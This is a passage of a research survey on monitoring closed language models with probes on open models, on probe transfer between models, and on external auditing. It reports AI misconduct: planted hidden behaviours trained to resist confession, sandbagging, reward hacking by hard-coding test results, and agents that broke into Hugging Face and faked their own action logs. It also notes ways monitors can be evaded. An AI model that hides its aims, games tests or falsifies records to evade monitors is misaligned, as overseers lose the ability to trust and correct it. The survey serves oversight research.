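A probe on the open model's hidden states can predict that the closed model will probably get a question wrong, even if it doesn't show why. For example, the open model may represent a question as obscure, while the closed model fails on it because of a hidden instruction. The prediction is still useful, but correcting the errors requires knowing their real cause, and a cause found inside the open model may not operate inside the closed one.

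Researchers have tried two ways to carry findings from one model to another. The first compares what drives the answers of an open and a closed model, using only what the closed service returns. The second moves a probe from one model into another, which requires the second model's hidden states.

### What two log-probabilities reveal

Chlenski and colleagues, a group at Meta, studied questions with a few fixed answers, such as "true" and "false". Just before it answers, a language model has a final hidden state z. Each token t in its vocabulary has its own fixed list of numbers, u_t, and the model computes

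log P(t) = z·u_t − C

The constant C depends on the scores of every token in the vocabulary, so an outsider who sees only a few log-probabilities can't work it out. But C is the same for all tokens, and it cancels when the outsider subtracts one log-probability from another:

ℓ = log P(true) − log P(false) = z·(u_true − u_false) = z·v

This difference, the log-odds, is a projection of the closed model's last hidden state onto the direction v, so it gives no information about the thousands of other directions. For example, if the hidden state z is (2, 1) and v is (1, −0.5), the log-odds are 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. If no other token has any probability, "true" has a probability of about 82% and "false" about 18%.

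To measure how much a sentence in the prompt influences the answer, the researchers delete it and run the model again:

Δℓ = ℓ(full prompt) − ℓ(prompt without the sentence) = Δz·v

Here Δz is the resulting change in the hidden state. Suppose deleting a sentence moves z from (2, 1) to (1, 2). The log-odds drop from 1.5 to 0, so the sentence had an influence of 1.5. If deleting another sentence moves z from (2, 1) to (2.5, 2), the log-odds stay at 1.5, so that sentence had no influence, although the state moved nearly as far. A sentence's influence therefore depends on how far the state moves along v.

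### How well open and closed models agree

The main benchmark was BoolQ, which has 3,270 yes-or-no questions, each with a passage of text. The group ran five open models themselves (Llama 3.1 8B and four sizes of Qwen 2.5) and used six others through commercial services. Three of the six, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, are closed. The other three are large Llama models whose weights are public, but the group treated them as closed. They excluded the Claude and GPT-5 families, which don't provide log-probabilities.

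They measured agreement by r², the squared correlation, which is the share of the variation in one model's values that a straight-line fit to the other's explains. The table gives medians over 30 pairs, each made up of an open model and one of the six other models.

| Measured in the open model | Compared with, in the closed model | Median r² |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | Log-odds | 0.669 |
| Influence of each sentence | Influence of each sentence | 0.404 |
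| How closely the state's movement follows v | Influence of each sentence | 0.267 |
| How far the state moves | Size of the influence, ignoring direction | 0.112 |
| Attention to each sentence | Influence of each sentence | 0.001 to 0.004 |

Attention weights determine how much a model draws on each earlier token as it updates a hidden state, and people often treat them as a measure of each token's importance. Average attention was very similar across the open models (median r² of 0.904), but it barely predicted which sentences drove a closed model's answer. One reason is that attention has no sign, while a sentence can push the answer either way. Average attention explained about 20% of the variation in the size of sentences' influence on another model. Among passage sentences alone, with sentence length controlled for, average and maximum attention each explained only 9% to 11%.

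The distance the hidden state moves was a better guide than the table suggests, because the overall figure is lowered by deletions from the system prompt (the instructions that precede the user's text). These deletions move the hidden state a long way but barely change the answer. Among passage sentences alone, the distance explained about 40% of the variation in how much deleting a sentence changed another model's answer.

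The r² of 0.669 for log-odds overstates how well the models agree. Two models that usually answer correctly will both have high log-odds when the answer is "true" and low log-odds when it is "false", which is enough to produce a high correlation. For Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o, r² was 0.66 over all questions but 0.42 and 0.35 within the two answer classes. The median over the 30 pairs also fell, to 0.429 and 0.333, while agreement on influences fell less, to 0.388 and 0.320.

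On questions that both models answered correctly, the models instead agreed more on influences than on log-odds. Within an answer class, r² was 0.533 and 0.489 for the influences but only 0.188 and 0.150 for the log-odds. So an open model that gives the same answers as a closed one may still be a poor guide to how confident the closed model is. Overall agreement on log-odds is still an easy way to choose an open model for comparison, because pairs that agreed more on log-odds nearly always agreed more on influences too (rank correlation 0.94).

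Several checks suggest that much of the disagreement about influences is real. Random variation between runs would still have allowed an r² of at least 0.913 for every pair. The group also shuffled one model's influences among sentences with the same role, the same position and the same answers from both models. This left an r² of 0.175, nearly all of it from deletions of the question itself. With passage sentences only, the r² between the open and closed models was 0.365, compared with 0.017 after shuffling, so the models do partly agree about the content of the passage.

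When the researchers deleted single words instead of sentences, agreement between open and closed models dropped to 0.130. They also had to leave out some of the cases where a closed model was most confident, because the services return only the 19 most probable tokens, and "false" may not be among them when a model assigns nearly all the probability to "true". For pairs that included GPT-4.1, about a quarter of the deletions were unusable.

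Explanations of a closed model, like probes, can become outdated when the model is updated. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite gave identical results in five repeated runs, but its influences correlated at only 0.925 with those from a run about two months earlier.

Models with similar outputs can also respond differently to new instructions. On ANLI, a test of whether one text implies another, GPT-4o's and GPT-4.1's log-odds were strongly correlated (r² of 0.84). But when the researchers replaced the system prompt, the shifts in those log-odds were only weakly correlated (r² below 0.1). If two closed models from one company respond so differently to the same change, an unrelated open model is unlikely to show how hidden instructions affect a closed one.

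### When the open model's explanation is more reliable

Agreement varies widely between questions, and the open model's results help identify where it is high. For each question, Chlenski and colleagues measured how strongly Qwen 2.5 14B's answer depended on a single sentence of the passage. In the third of questions where this dependence was strongest, the most influential sentence for Qwen was also the most influential for GPT-4o 82% of the time, compared with 47% on the remaining questions. In that top third, picking a sentence at random would match 29% of the time, and picking the one that shares the most words with the question would match 63%. The other five targets gave similar results.

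Choosing questions by Qwen's confidence did not help, because a model can be confident without relying on any one sentence. The method also works mainly for "true" answers, which made up at least 82% of the top third. A true answer usually appears in one sentence of the passage, but a false answer often depends on something missing from the passage, and deleting sentences can't reveal that dependence.

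In the top third of questions, when the target was wrong and Qwen gave the same wrong answer, their most influential sentences matched 66% to 80% of the time. When the target was wrong but Qwen was right, the sentences matched only 40% to 49% of the time, no better than on the remaining questions. An open model can therefore help explain the errors it shares with the target, but it is little help with errors the target makes alone, which are also the hardest for an observer probe to predict. Researchers can see whether the two models gave the same answer, so they can at least discard the open model's explanation when the answers differ.

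Finding that both models' answers depend on the same sentence doesn't show that the models process it the same way, since they could misread it differently. To find out how a model processes the sentence, a researcher would have to examine and alter its hidden states, which a closed service doesn't allow.

### Running one model's probe inside another

If a probe trained on one model still worked on the next, a provider that can read its own models' hidden states could avoid grading new answers for each model. *CHORD* found that ordinary probes don't transfer this way. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos also got chance-level results when they moved ordinary probes between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

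Suppose model A's hidden state for a question is (3, 4) and its state for a reference question is (1, 0). Model B has the same arrangement rotated by 90 degrees, so its states are (−4, 3) and (0, 1). A probe that reads only the first number of the question's state gets 3 from model A and −4 from model B. But the angle between the two states is 53 degrees in both models, so a probe that reads the angle would work equally well in either.

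Bakker and Louizos use this idea on a larger scale. They choose a few hundred shared examples, called anchors, and run them through every model. They then replace each new hidden state h(x) with a list of its angles to the anchors a₁ to a_k:

r(x) = [angle(h(x), h(a₁)), …, angle(h(x), h(a_k))], where angle(u, w) = arccos(u·w / (‖u‖‖w‖))

With 300 anchors, every model produces a list of 300 angles in the same order, called a *relative representation*, whatever the length of its hidden states. The researchers join the states from all layers end to end before computing the angles, so they don't have to match layers between models. They train a logistic regression on one model's angles and apply it unchanged to a second model, without using graded answers from the second model.

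The table gives AUROCs averaged over several open models. For the last column, the researchers chose the probe that worked best on other models, without using any labels from the target.

| What the probe predicts | Ordinary probe trained on the target | Angle probe trained on the target | Average angle probe from another model | Chosen angle probe from another model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a MATH solution will be correct | 0.779 | 0.818 | 0.752 | 0.780 |
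| The correct option, TruthfulQA | 0.894 | 0.891 | 0.725 | 0.731 |
| The correct option, MMLU | 0.948 | 0.962 | 0.959 | 0.962 |
| The correct option, SciQ | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.992 | 0.993 |

Only the first row is about a model's errors. In the other three, the probe reads the hidden state just before the model answers and predicts which of two options is true, regardless of which one the model chooses. A provider could compare that prediction with the model's choice to find likely errors, but the scores don't measure how well this would work. The near-perfect results on MMLU and SciQ show that models represent true answers in similar ways, but they don't show that the models make similar mistakes.

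On mathematics, the probe reads the first 128 tokens of a solution and predicts whether the finished solution will be correct. The chosen probe from another model kept 88% of the angle probe's advantage over chance (0.280 out of 0.318) and did as well as an ordinary probe trained directly on the target. Averaged within each group of tasks, the chosen probes kept at least 85% of this advantage. The lowest figure was for detecting unsafe replies, where AUROC fell from 0.949 to 0.864 on one dataset and from 0.875 to 0.836 on the other. The losses were larger when measured by the share of cases the probes caught at a 10% false-alarm rate.

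These averages include some complete failures. The drop on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, comes mostly from Llama-3.2-3B, the least accurate model on that test. Every probe moved to it scored near chance, although a probe trained on it worked well. The same happened with gpt-oss-20b on mathematics, where the moved probe scored 0.524 and a probe trained on the model scored about 0.785. In both cases the target's hidden states contained the information needed to predict errors, but not in the arrangement the moved probe had learned. Without graded answers from the target, a provider could not directly detect such a failure.

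A difference in model size did not by itself prevent transfer. A probe trained on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to predict the correct option on MMLU scored 0.948 on the 70-billion-parameter version, close to the 0.960 of a probe trained on the larger model itself. A probe transferred from the larger model to the smaller one scored near chance. Poor transfer to weak models matters less to someone monitoring a leading model, but transfer to gpt-oss-20b was also poor, and it is not a weak model, so a strong target doesn't guarantee that a probe will transfer.

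A moved probe can also still work after some change in the type of problem. Bakker and Louizos moved probes to a new model and, at the same time, from MATH to the easier problems of GSM8K, and got an AUROC of 0.705. An ordinary probe that stayed in its own model scored 0.630 after the same change of problems.

### Learning a translation between models

Another approach is to learn to convert each model's hidden states into a common format. In *Beyond Token Probes*, Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues (2025) built an error detector called ACT-ViT that treats a model's hidden states like an image, with layers as rows, the answer's tokens as columns, and the numbers in each hidden state as colour values. ACT-ViT shrinks this grid to 8 rows and up to 100 columns. It then multiplies every hidden state by a matrix specific to that model, called an adapter, and passes the result to a larger network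 that all the models share.

To add a new model, the researchers leave the shared network unchanged and train only an adapter. They tested this by training the network on two of three open models (Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B) and adapting it to the third. On 13 of 15 model-dataset combinations, the adapted detector beat both the third model's output probabilities and ordinary probes trained on that model. Its AUROC averaged 0.847, compared with 0.826 for the ordinary probes.

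Most of that gain seems to come from reading many layers and tokens at once. When Bar-Shalom and colleagues trained the same kind of detector from scratch on each model and dataset, it averaged 0.844. The shared network did no worse for having learned from other models, so the signs of an error must be similar enough across these three models for a linear conversion to align them. But the shared network had learned from the other two models' answers on the same five datasets, so the test didn't show whether it would work on a new subject.

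An adapter needs graded answers from the new model, while relative representations need only one pass over the anchors. The graded answers could be worth collecting for a target like gpt-oss-20b, because the adapter can then learn how that model arranges its representations instead of assuming a shared arrangement.

Both methods read the target's hidden states on every question, so only a closed model's provider, or an auditor it admits, could use them. Both studies used open models, so neither shows how well a probe would transfer to a leading closed one. Even a provider would need to check whether transferring the probe improves on leaving it in the open model. Ashuach and colleagues found that self-probes had no advantage over observer probes in mathematics, although their probes read only the question, not the start of a solution.

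### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

A probe trained on one model would be easy to use on another if all capable models came to represent the world in the same way. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different kinds of data. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Images and text correspond to the shadows, and models trained on either would gradually recover the reality behind them. One reason to expect convergence is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks leaves models with less room to differ.

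Huh and colleagues' main evidence comes from comparing which items each model places close together. For every item, they list its k nearest neighbours in each of two models and calculate the share that appears in both lists. If four of an item's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both models, its score is 0.4. Using images from Wikipedia and their captions, they found that better language models agreed more with vision models.

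Later work has weakened the claim. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argue that larger models can look more alike for purely statistical reasons. Some common similarity measures give unrelated models higher scores when their hidden states have more dimensions. Deeper models also have more pairs of layers to compare, so the best match tends to score higher by chance. To correct for both effects, the researchers shuffled the items in one model many times and counted only similarity above what the shuffled data produced. Most of the convergence in overall geometry then disappeared. Models still agreed on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart those neighbours are. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) make the related criticism that the hypothesis claims a much stronger kind of agreement than overlapping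 neighbours can establish.

A high similarity score may not reflect anything the models have learned. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared open models on 800 reasoning problems using centered kernel alignment, which measures how well two models agree on the similarities between all pairs of items. Pairs of models with random weights scored 0.864, while trained pairs scored 0.612. Trained models were also more alike on problems most of them failed (0.897) than on problems most of them solved (0.830), although mathematics showed the opposite pattern. If the similarity came from a shared picture of reality, it should be greatest on problems the models solve.

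Usama and Chang also tested whether the models use the information about correctness that they share. Probes trained on one model predicted another model's correctness with 66% accuracy, barely above the 62.9% from always guessing the more common outcome. When the researchers removed the part of the hidden state that best predicted correctness, only 1.5% to 5.5% of the model's answers changed. The models may hold the same information elsewhere in their hidden states, so this doesn't prove that they don't use it. But it means that part of a hidden state can predict errors without causing them, which is a reason not to treat an observer probe's weights as an explanation.

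The success of relative representations supports a moderate version of the hypothesis. A fixed probe can work in a second model only if both models place new questions in similar positions relative to the anchors. The exact positions seem to matter less. In one test, Bakker and Louizos hid which anchors corresponded across the two models and tried to recover the matches from the distances between anchors. They recovered only 20.7% of the matches, but probes using this mostly wrong matching still kept more than 90% of their original AUROC.

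The results on sentence influence count against the stronger claim that a single matrix A converts the open model's hidden states into the closed model's, so that z_closed ≈ A·z_open, and also matches up the directions that separate "true" from "false". If it did, the closed model's log-odds, and each sentence's influence on them, would be a constant multiple of the open model's. The r² for influences would then be close to 1, far above the median of 0.404. Chlenski and colleagues point out that looser kinds of similarity are still possible.

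An intervention in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) provides the best evidence that models also use their representations in similar ways. For each word, the paper computes the change to a hidden state that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word. These change vectors mostly match across language and vision models after a single rotation, like the turned arrangement in the two-number example. When the researchers rotated a word's vector from a text-only model and added it to a vision-language model's representation of one region of an image, the vision-language model reported a different object in that region.

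That experiment covers word meanings, which models can learn from almost any large dataset, but not the rarer facts that private errors often depend on.

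## What can outside auditors and monitors conclude?

An outsider with an observer probe can find a closed model's ordinary mistakes faster than by checking answers at random. The probe can't show that the remaining answers are correct, and it is poorly suited to finding deliberate misconduct. The table lists five uses, what each one needs, and the strongest claim it can support.

| Use | Access | Graded answers | Warranted claim |
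|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing answers to check | The target's questions and answers | Hundreds or thousands, from similar work | Flagged answers are wrong more often than the rest |
| Choosing test questions | An ordinary account | Enough to train the probe, then every test answer | The target gets these particular questions wrong |
| Watching a service | Live questions and answers | A new random sample whenever scores shift | The questions or answers have changed |
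| Certifying an error rate | A random sample of real answers | Usually 200 or more, from the current version | The rate was within a stated range on this workload |
| Finding misconduct | Many varied conversations, ideally also the model's internals and training records | Confirmed examples, which rarely exist | The model does this particular thing |

### Flags and false alarms

Suppose a monitor catches 60% of a target's errors and also flags 10% of its correct answers. Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier, its AUROC is about 0.86, roughly what the best observer reached on closed models in the routing experiments. The share of its flags that are right depends on how often the target is wrong:

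share of flags that are right = e·t / (e·t + (1 − e)·f)

Here e is the target's error rate, t is the share of errors the monitor catches, and f is the share of correct answers it flags. The table applies the formula to 1,000 answers.

| | 20% of answers wrong | 2% of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 200 | 20 |
| Errors flagged | 120 | 12 |
| Correct answers flagged | 80 | 98 |
| Flags that are right | 60% | 11% |

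The monitor ranks answers equally well in both columns. With a 2% error rate, a reviewer who reads all 110 flagged answers finds 12 of the 20 errors, while 110 answers picked at random would include about two. The flags therefore save a lot of reading when a person makes the final decision. But a system that automatically withheld every flagged answer would block about eight correct answers for each wrong one. To catch 60% of errors with half its flags correct, the monitor would have to flag no more than about 1.2% of correct answers.

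At a 20% error rate, the monitor still misses 80 errors. A company using it can therefore tell customers that it checks the riskiest answers, but not that the remaining answers are reliable.

### Choosing test questions

An auditor can also use a question-only probe to find a target's weak points. The probe's scores don't need to be calibrated for this, because the auditor confirms each failure by grading every test answer.

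However, the failure rate on questions chosen this way overstates the target's error rate. In the earlier example of 1,000 answers with 200 errors, a probe with an AUROC of 0.834 put 112 errors among the 200 riskiest answers. An auditor who tested only those 200 questions would find that the target got 56% wrong, compared with 20% across all 1,000. The selection also favours questions that many models find hard, so it will tend to miss errors specific to the target.

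An auditor should draw some of the test cases at random from the workload. After grading these cases, the auditor can use them to certify an error rate, with or without the probe's scores. The certificate should state the model version, its settings, the workload and the dates.

### Watching a service for changes

A company that uses a closed model can run an observer on its own questions every day. If a question-only probe's average score rises, the questions have become harder or moved to a new subject, but the score can't show whether the target has changed. An answer-reading probe's average can also move when the target's answers change, though a harmless change in writing style might have the same effect. A shift in either average is a reason to grade a new sample, but it doesn't measure the new error rate.

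Sometimes the target changes because a reseller has replaced it. Many customers reach closed models through resellers, which control where each request goes. A reseller can save money by charging for one model and sending some or all requests to a cheaper one. For those requests, the customer's probe predicts the errors of a model the customer isn't using.

In *KBF* (Knowledge-Boundary Fingerprinting), Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) present a test for such substitutions that needs only text. Most models give the same answer to questions about common facts, and a single model gives varying answers about very obscure ones. On some questions of intermediate obscurity, a model keeps giving the same answer, sometimes a wrong one, while other models often answer differently.

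The auditor first asks the official service to propose obscure numerical facts. The auditor then asks it about each fact several times with different wording or settings, and stores the questions that always get the same answer, along with those answers. Next, the auditor asks the official service these questions once more to measure how often its new answers differ from the stored ones. Finally, the auditor puts the same questions to the reseller and counts the answers that differ from the stored ones.

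For example, suppose the official service disagrees with 10 of its 100 stored answers. To be cautious, the auditor assumes a true disagreement rate of about 19%, the 99% upper confidence limit. If the reseller disagrees on 20 answers, it passes. If it disagrees on 30, the auditor concludes that the reseller's service differs from the official one, because the chance of at least 30 disagreements at the assumed rate is below 1%. Under KBF, the auditor draws this conclusion whenever the chance is below 5%.

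In tests on 16 commercial models, KBF caught all 155 substitutions in which the replacement was cheaper or in the same price tier. It raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself, or in 30 more under varied settings. If those 46 trials were independent, the false-alarm rate could still be up to about 6%. The test flagged 7 of 28 actual reseller endpoints, whereas a 6% false-alarm rate would produce about two flags. Once the answers are stored, checking a reseller of GPT-6 Astra costs about $0.67. In simulations, an extended version caught 95% of resellers that replaced the model on only 15% of requests.

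KBF gets part of its power from wrong answers that one model repeats and others don't share, which are the errors that observer probes predict worst. A reseller could defeat it by recognising the test questions and sending only those to the genuine model. The test compares a reseller with the official service, so it isn't designed to detect changes made by the provider. An auditor could later resend the stored questions to the official service and treat a rise in disagreements as a reason to collect new labels for the probe.

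### Why misconduct differs from error

Observer probes rely largely on difficulty that models share, but a hidden aim need not be related to difficulty. A model trained to favour one country's interests could do so on a simple policy question and then answer a hard chemistry question honestly. The observer doesn't share that aim, so its hidden state for the policy question contains no information about it.

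Graded answers only partly solve this problem. An auditor who already suspects the bias can label the biased answers and train a probe to predict which topics trigger it, but an auditor looking for unknown behaviour has no such labels.

Ordinary grades can disguise misconduct. Suppose a target deliberately fails questions about dangerous chemistry so that it appears harmless. A probe trained on its grades will learn to predict errors on these questions, just as it would for a model that is bad at chemistry. A probe trained on other models' results might predict success instead, and the auditor could then investigate the unexpected failures. But a gap in the target's training could produce the same failures.

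An observer that reads the answer is more likely to detect misconduct that is visible in the text, such as invented citations. Many kinds of misconduct, such as steering a lonely user toward emotional dependence, involve no false statement. A probe trained to find errors has no basis for flagging those answers.

Misconduct may also be very rare. If it occurs in one conversation in 10,000, a monitor that catches 60% of cases and flags 10% of innocent conversations raises about 1,700 flags for every real case it finds.

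### Searching for planted behaviours

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measures how well different tools uncover misconduct that researchers have planted in a model. The researchers trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic, and another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions. They used two methods to plant each behaviour and two more to train the models not to admit it.

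Sheshadri and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 as an automated investigator to question each model and then make ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if another model judged at least one guess correct. The investigator could always use ordinary chat, and in most configurations it also had one extra tool. They ran every combination of model and tool 16 times.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
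|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with prompts written by a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of the reply, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without a helper model | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Altering hidden states to encourage honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are *black-box*: they use only the target's inputs and outputs. A second model helped by writing many varied prompts, and nobody read its hidden states. Outside auditors may still be unable to use these tools, because continuing raw text requires removing the chat format, which many closed services don't allow. An auditor with only ordinary chat access should expect a result closer to 35.5%.

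*White-box* tools read or change the target's hidden states. The five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that were relatively easy to audit, but lowered the rate by about 3.5 to 4 points on models with the stronger training against confession. In the hardest group, no tool of either kind beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

These averages partly reflect how well the investigator used the evidence. For a model that cheats on programming tasks by hard-coding the expected test results, one white-box tool revealed features related to competitive programming, but the investigator still asked only general questions about puzzles and code. Another model's hidden behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation. The investigator found it in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, in 14 with a tool that describes hidden states in words, and in 15 with two of the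 black-box tools that use a helper model.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a later white-box tool that did better. It uses two copies of the target model, one trained to turn a hidden state into a written description and the other to reconstruct the hidden state from that description. Investigators with this tool outperformed the baselines on a deliberately misaligned model. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool also revealed cases in which the model represented its situation as a test without writing this down.

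It is still unclear whether internal access beats well-designed questioning. Neither study resolves this for observers, because the white-box tools in both use the target's own hidden states. Sheshadri and colleagues also acknowledge that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that arise by accident.

### Probes for reward hacking

Misconduct can also arise without anyone deliberately causing it. In *reward hacking*, a model earns a high score without doing the intended task, for example by copying the answer key. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect this from a model's own hidden states. The researchers found a direction associated with cheating by comparing average hidden states on simple, artificial code examples. Their probes caught some cases that a language model reading the target's written reasoning had missed.

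Goodfire found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs by three leading open models on three benchmarks. Its examples include reasoning about hidden tests and copying solutions from memory. If half of all runs involve cheating, 86% of the flags from the monitor in the earlier example would be correct, so false alarms would matter little. Ordinary use may involve much less cheating, and a much smaller share of the monitor's flags would then be correct.

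Because these probes read the model that is cheating, their success doesn't show that an observer model could detect the cheating too. Some evidence suggests an observer could detect cheating that is visible in a transcript. One of the texts that most strongly activated Goodfire's direction was a passage about computers designed to do well on speed tests, even though the model was only reading it. Another open model might respond similarly when it reads a closed agent's account of how it fooled a grader. The observer can't detect cheating this way if the transcript contains no sign of it.

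### What outsiders can see now

The largest AI companies have begun to promise auditors more access than a paid account provides. A Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026 to "monitor model safety". Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the commitments are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

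A company can promise to hire an auditor without saying what the auditor may examine. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had started to receive access similar to an employee's. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms, which can include access to training data, monitoring systems and saved copies of models from different stages of training. Goodfire will analyse the models' internals.

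OpenAI may ask Apollo Research, another of the four, to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but it may not ask for this just because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they provide less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

Outsiders can get a lot of evidence about a model without getting access to the model itself, as an investigation from the summer of 2026 shows. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They received about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents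 had exchanged. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers.

According to Redwood Research's version of the report, the investigators couldn't run the main model involved and had to request data instead of retrieving it themselves. METR had previously asked for more access, which, according to The Decoder, would let investigators run every model involved, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, and search the training data for similar incidents.

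In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had faked records of their own actions, so that the transcript showed one command while the computer ran another. Every case METR found was a small, obvious test, but METR couldn't rule out subtler ones. An observer reading such a transcript would treat the false record as true.

Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. Other agents running the same model had taken part in the attack, and METR couldn't rule out that the analysing agents' reports were deliberately misleading. A probe on an unrelated open model might have given the investigators a second way to choose which transcripts to read. They would have had to label examples first, and the probe would have run on the same altered records.

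Providers can monitor their models' hidden states directly. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes this as a growing priority at Anthropic, which already runs some monitors in production that are based on internal activity. The team doesn't yet consider such tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

Lindsey is concerned that methods based on outputs and written reasoning will catch less as models do more reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. An observer also depends on text, so it has the same weakness.

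### A stopgap or an excuse

Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, recommends running a smaller open model on the same inputs as a closed one and reading the open model's hidden states. Henry calls this a proxy and only a partial answer. Its main advantage is that a customer can start today without the provider's permission. The comparison of self-probes with observer probes on open models suggests that, for ordinary mistakes, the customer may also lose little by reading a different model.

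Another advantage of a customer's own probe is its independence from the provider. Henry cites research in which attackers reduced a probe's detection rate to zero, but only when they had access to the probe or control over the model's training. A provider has both for its own monitors. It has no access to a probe that a customer keeps private, although it could still train its model to write text that looks harmless. Even if auditors had full access, private probes would therefore still be useful to customers, who could check a provider's claims about accuracy on their own work.

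A provider could cite this outside monitoring as proof of independent scrutiny while refusing outsiders access to its models, training records and internal tests. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. An observer outside the company would have missed it too, because about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and customers had no output from it to analyse.

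The case for using an observer probe as a stopgap is therefore strong for customers checking answers but weak for auditors assessing whether a model is safe. Auditors who use one can publish a list of what they couldn't examine, which makes it harder for the provider to misuse the result. Apollo Research has promised that its reports on OpenAI will include the questions it couldn't assess. The list for an observer-based audit would include the target's hidden states, its training data and every model the company hasn't released.
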